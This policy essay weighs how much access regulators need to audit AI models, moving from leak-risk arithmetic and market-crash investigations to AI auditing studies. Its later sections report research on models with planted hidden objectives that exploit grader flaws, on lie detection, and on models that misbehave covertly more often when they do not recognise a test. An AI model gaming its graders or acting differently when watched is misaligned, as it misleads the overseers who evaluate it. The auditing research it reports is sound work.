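Suppose each holder of a file has a 2% chance of having it stolen in any year, and the holders' risks are independent. With five holders, the chance that all of them keep it safe for a year is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 9.6%.

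The 2% figure is only an illustration, because nobody has good data on how often organisations lose frontier models. The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions.

| Holders and their yearly risks | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| Developer alone, 2% | 2% |
| Developer and one regulator, 2% each | 4.0% |
| Five holders, 2% each | 9.6% |
| Developer 2%, well-protected regulator 0.5% | 2.5% |
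| Developer 2%, badly protected regulator 10% | 11.8% |
| Five holders, about 2% each, with half of each one's risk coming from the same flaw | 5.9% |

The added risk depends mostly on the regulator's own security. A regulator with a 0.5% risk adds about half a percentage point, while one with a 10% risk adds nearly ten. The developer's security makes little difference. If the developer's risk were 10%, a regulator with a 2% risk would still add 1.8 points, compared with about 2 points if the developer were very secure. Poor security at the developer therefore does little to justify giving the regulator a copy, though it is a strong reason to require the developer to improve.

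If all five holders use the same software and one flaw would expose them all, their leaks will tend to happen together. The chance of at least one leak is then lower than 9.6%, as in the last row, because the shared flaw would have been a risk even with a single holder. But connections between holders can also raise each one's risk. For instance, a password stolen from a regulator might open the developer's servers.

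A model may also have more than one holder before a regulator becomes one. Many developers run their models in data centres owned by cloud companies, which hold encrypted copies or control the machines that use them. A regulator could then be the third or fourth organisation for a thief to attack. Each additional holder adds slightly less to the total risk than the one before, but in the 2% example the fourth would still add about 1.9 percentage points.

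The length of time the weights are held matters as much as the number of holders. Over ten years, a 2% yearly risk gives one holder about an 18% chance of a leak, and gives five independent holders about a 64% chance of at least one. A regulator that held the weights for one month and then deleted them would add only about 0.17 percentage points of risk in total. To do that, it would have to find and delete every copy, including backups and any on an outside expert's computer. If a copy remained, the risk would continue each year, and nobody would know to protect the file.

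## What deeper access reveals and whether regulators can use it

Giving a regulator a copy of source code or model weights adds some risk of theft, so it makes sense only if the regulator learns something it could not learn more safely. Financial investigators have explained market accidents and proved manipulation with very different amounts of access, and they have needed source code less often than one might expect.

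### The flash crash in the order records

In September 2010, CFTC and SEC staff published a joint report on the flash crash, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. They worked from order and trade records and interviews with traders, not from source code.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. In 14 seconds these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster even though few people wanted to buy. Then an automatic control at the exchange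 paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

Only a record of the whole market could show contracts circulating among firms in this way. Any one firm's code might have looked harmless. The most important design detail was the 9% target, which the fund or its broker could explain in a sentence.

CME Group, which ran the exchange, thought the report overstated the role of the fund, whose contracts made up only 1.3% of that day's E-Mini volume. Reading the fund's code would not have settled the disagreement, because it was about how everyone else had reacted.

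The report had a serious gap. In April 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with spoofing the same futures on the day of the crash. His program kept large sell orders a few steps above the current price and moved them whenever the price moved, so they rarely traded. Prosecutors counted more than 19,000 changes to these orders that day. His part in the crash is disputed, partly because he switched the program off before the steepest fall. But he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

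The exchange had records of his orders all along. An outside trader who had studied market data reportedly pointed investigators to the pattern. The agencies' analysis had been too shallow, and a copy of every firm's code would have given the same staff more to look through.

### Old code on one Knight Capital server

The SEC's October 2013 order against Knight Capital describes a more ordinary software failure. Knight had written new code for the program that sent customers' orders to exchanges. The code reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked that the eighth had it.

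When the market opened on 1 August 2012, orders carrying the switch reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Power Peg should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that tracked how much had been filled, and had not retested the function. The server turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes.

A careful reader of the old code might have noticed the abandoned function and its broken counter. But a regulator that asked for Knight's current program would have received the new version, which worked. To find the fault, the regulator would have had to know which version each server was running.

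The SEC blamed Knight's controls at least as much as its code. Knight did not require a second person to review the installation, and it had no check comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones. Before trading began, the system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

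An examiner could have found most of these weaknesses by asking how Knight installed software and who approved it. FINRA asked trading firms similar questions the following year.

### Evidence of intent

Code is more useful for proving what a trader meant to do. In 2011 Michael Coscia, a futures trader, used two programs that placed a small order on one side of the market and much larger orders on the other. On CME's exchange, 35.61% of his small orders traded but only 0.08% of his large ones did, according to the appeal ruling in *United States v. Coscia* (2017).

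Those figures are very suspicious, but honest traders cancel most of their orders too. Prosecutors therefore also relied on how the programs worked. The programs cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, as soon as the small order filled, or if one of the large orders began to trade. Jeremiah Park, who wrote the programs, testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to work like a decoy. A jury convicted Coscia in 2015, and the appeal court upheld the verdict.

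The SEC had similar evidence against Athena Capital Research, a high-frequency firm that settled in 2014 for $1 million without admitting wrongdoing. The agency found that for six months in 2009 Athena used a program called Gravy to push the closing prices of Nasdaq stocks in its favour. In the last seconds of the day, the firm accounted for more than 70% of trading in the affected stocks. Trade records could show that share but not why Athena traded so heavily, so the SEC used internal e-mails, including one telling staff to make sure that Gravy always traded in large enough size.

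In both cases, people's words showed what the software was for. Without such evidence, knowing what a program does may not be enough to establish intent. Prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had built a tool for Sarao that kept orders at the back of the queue. It was fairly clear what the tool did, but not whether Thakkar knew that Sarao would use it for spoofing. In 2019 a judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case.

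Investigators in the Coscia and Athena cases already had a suspect when they examined the programs, and ordinary legal process was enough to get the code. These cases show that code can be useful to investigators, but they do little to justify a standing power to collect it from everyone.

### The argument for looking inside AI models

No programmer writes the rules that an AI model follows, so an investigator has nobody like Park to question. The developer may not know why its model misbehaves. The case for deep access is therefore stronger for AI than for trading.

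Casper and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in 2024. They pointed out that an examiner who sees only outputs can test just a tiny share of possible inputs, and may miss a fault triggered by one rare phrase. An examiner with access to the model's internals can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt push the model towards a bad answer. They based these points on other people's research and did not compare auditors with different levels of access.

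Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere ran such a comparison the next year, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). They gave a model a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the automatic grader used in training. For example, the model had learned in training that graders liked recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes where it did not belong. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth team failed to find it when it could only send the model questions.

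The result was striking, but the experiment was very small. Only one team had limited access, and it might have been unlucky or less skilled. The other teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success does not show which they needed. The researchers had also planted documents in the training data that described the grader's supposed flaws, and a team could find these by searching for the right words. If a model picked up a bad aim by accident, the data might contain no such documents.

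Later work has been less favourable to white-box methods. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) had an AI agent investigate 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, using different sets of tools. Tools that examined the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only questioned the model in many different ways. Some tools produced good evidence when tested separately, but the agent failed to use it. Goyal and colleagues also cite a comparison in which lie detectors that read a model's internals did only slightly better than those that read its text.

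### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

Goyal and colleagues then varied three of an auditor's resources together: access to the model, the number of queries, and computing power. They published results for three tasks in November 2026.

For each combination of resources, they trained a small neural network to do the auditor's job. They trained it on labelled examples, such as replies they knew to be lies, and tested it on new ones. They repeated this 64 times for each combination, changing the data and the random starting point. They measured computing power by the size of this network. The lowest level of access was the model's answer alone. Higher levels added the probabilities or score behind the answer, then the internal layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

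The table gives errors for the fairness task and detection scores for the other two. A detection score is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen bad reply as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task and models tested | More access | More queries | A larger detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people (1,650 small classifiers) | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts it by 0.04 to 0.10, unless the detector is small | Cuts it by 0.02 to 0.10 |
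| Spot a reply that the developer has swapped for the reply to another question (1,500 small classifiers) | Adds about 0.19 in all | Help up to about 100 per model | Rarely helps, except over the very smallest |
| Spot a language model's lies (four models with 24 to 72 billion weights) | The first internal layer adds 0.13, and each later one 0.01 or less | Add 0.17 without internal layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 when data is plentiful |

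The fairness result is expected because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers. An auditor needs enough answers to estimate those averages and gains little from knowing how the model produced each one. A regulator checking a lending model for discrimination could therefore ask for more queries rather than deeper access.

The swapped replies simulated a dishonest developer. When the auditor asked about one case, the developer returned the model's real answer to a different but plausible one. If the auditor saw only yes-or-no answers, her score stayed at about 0.50 however many queries she made. The internal layers helped because they carried traces of the question the model had actually received. A developer could fake those values too, but inventing consistent values for several layers is harder than changing an answer.

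Lie detection is the clearest example of more data partly replacing access to a model's internals. With 3,000 conversations but no internal layers, the detector scored 0.90. With only 100 conversations and one layer, it scored 0.92, and with 3,000 conversations and one layer, it scored 0.98. If a developer refused to open even one layer, an auditor could recover much of the loss by collecting more conversations. The tradeoff varied between models, with the detector scoring 0.78 from text alone on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma.

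The detectors were trained on lies from models that had been told to deceive, and they were much worse at detecting other kinds of lies. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 on the kind they were trained on to 0.67 on others. On one kind, where a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the scores for two of the models were close to guessing. More data often made these scores worse, and more access sometimes did too, probably because the detectors had learned details specific to the original lies. A detector that did very well in the laboratory could therefore mislead a regulator looking for an unfamiliar kind of deception.

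The study has other limits, most of which Goyal and colleagues acknowledge. The classifiers in the first two tasks took just five inputs each and were tiny compared with a frontier model. A real auditor would not have thousands of replies already marked as lies, and would choose each question based on the last answer, which the simulated auditor could not do. Another method might also get more out of the same resources. Access stopped at reading the internal layers, so the study does not show what an auditor could gain by retraining the model or reading its training data. Writing these numbers into law would be unwise, but they suggest that a regulator should decide what it wants to find out before deciding how much access to demand.

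### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) bases its case on this problem, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary customer cannot edit a model's reasoning in this way.

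A model's written reasoning sometimes doesn't show that it suspects it is being tested. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, the model stated this suspicion 0.8% of the time, while its internal signals indicated it 6.5% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to test-awareness in this model and in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to see a model's raw reasoning and internal activity, fine-tune the model, and test versions with weaker safeguards. If a developer's staff can switch off a model's awareness of tests, outside evaluators should be able to as well.

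The organisation evaluates models for all the leading developers, so it would benefit from a rule requiring more of this work. It also wrote the piece with the auditing institute AVERI. The measurements are still good reason to worry, but they do not justify the organisation's advice to assume that awareness always distorts black-box results. According to Anthropic's figures, the signals were absent from most tests of Mythos Preview. Some experiments also do not need access to the weights, since a developer could let an evaluator edit a model's reasoning through a remote connection.

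Another answer is to watch the system in real use. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced emissions during it. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road, without seeing the code. Regulators could likewise compare a model's behaviour in tests with logs of its ordinary work. That would catch frequent misbehaviour but would be a bad way to discover rare, catastrophic misbehaviour.

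### What training details and internal documents add

Much of what happened during training cannot be recovered from a model's weights. An examiner may want to know whether the developer trained the model on questions like those in its safety tests, since a good score would then be weak evidence that the model is safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes this point about alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model has the aims its developer intended. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether training improved the model's aims or merely taught it to do well on the benchmark.

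Intermediate versions are useful for a similar reason. If a model deceives its users, an examiner can test earlier versions to find when the deception began, then check what the developer changed then. With only the final weights, she could study the behaviour closely and still not know how to prevent it in the next model.

Developers rely on such information themselves. As part of its safety case, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the particular training processes the company used were unlikely to have produced severe hidden misalignment. Nobody could check that claim from the weights alone.

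Even a small amount of internal information can fill a gap that testing leaves. In June 2026, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model did well enough that METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities without harder tasks. The results were consistent with a steady rate of progress, and a little extra evidence from Anthropic supported that reading.

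METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with access to nonpublic material. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and it expected the company to revise the public version.

Its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered that section of the August report and was based only on the internal version. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less trust in the company's safeguards and alignment training. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

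These reviewers had no special access to the model, but reading a fuller document changed their view of the monitoring, as a log or an e-mail might have changed an examiner's view of Knight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company removed nothing.

In November METR published a deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version of the August report had described the speed-up as significant but below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but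 thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The difference between "less than two" and 1.97 is small, and METR's own estimate of about two was very uncertain. But the difference matters because a company's safety rules may depend on whether the figure is above or below a threshold. An outsider who had read only the public report would have thought the margin was larger.

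The public still can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. By contrast, METR noted few important omissions in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all supplied information.

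Cotra, who works at METR, argues that the companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify. She wants investigators to produce new evidence about risk and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the evaluator. Publication would reveal some trade secrets, but it would also make up for a shortage of government experts, because a regulator could draw on criticism from people it did not employ.

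### Whether regulators have the people and computers

In 2016 the CFTC had about 700 employees and a budget of $250 million to oversee all US futures markets and most of the swaps market. The administration asked Congress for $330 million for the following year but did not get the increase. The agency could pay more than most federal agencies, but trading firms could pay programmers far more than the CFTC could.

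At 300 lines an hour, a reasonable speed for careful review, one person would need about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work, to read the million lines of code at a firm like RGM Advisors. The firm would have changed the program many times by then. The CFTC could have reviewed a few suspicious functions, but it could not have routinely inspected the whole industry's code.

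AI has weakened this objection. A current model can read a million lines of code in hours and pick out the parts that cancel orders, which a specialist can then check. The regulator would need somewhere secure to run the model, since sending the code to an AI company would give one more party access to the secret.

Reading weights is harder to automate because researchers still disagree about which methods work. CAISI has fewer than 200 staff, and Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for the 2024 financial year. The ordinary federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000, a fraction of what an experienced researcher can earn at a leading developer. A government can do better if it chooses to. The UK's AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 and has access to national supercomputers.

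The European AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, policy officials and technical specialists. It has put out a tender of about €9 million for outside work on evaluating risks, and it can appoint experts to use its new power to demand model weights. Outside experts help it get around its own hiring limits, though it will be competing with developers for the same few people.

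Simple tests of a model require less computing hardware than deep ones. Suppose the AI Office obtained a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips could just about hold it and would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Retraining all the weights by a common method takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 16 terabytes in total, which would require at least 114 such chips. Methods that need less memory change only a small part of the model. The office could also require the developer to provide the machines, which would avoid most of the expense and the need for the office to have its own copy of the model.

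A regulator can learn something useful with a small staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's autumn investigation took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or roughly 27 weeks of one person's work. The investigators held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic gave them free use of its models, which they mostly used to analyse data. At that rate, a dozen people of similar ability could investigate about 20 such questions a year. A regulator with a dozen such people could make good use of logs, training records and interviews straight away, while one without them could demand a model's weights but would have little idea how to use them.
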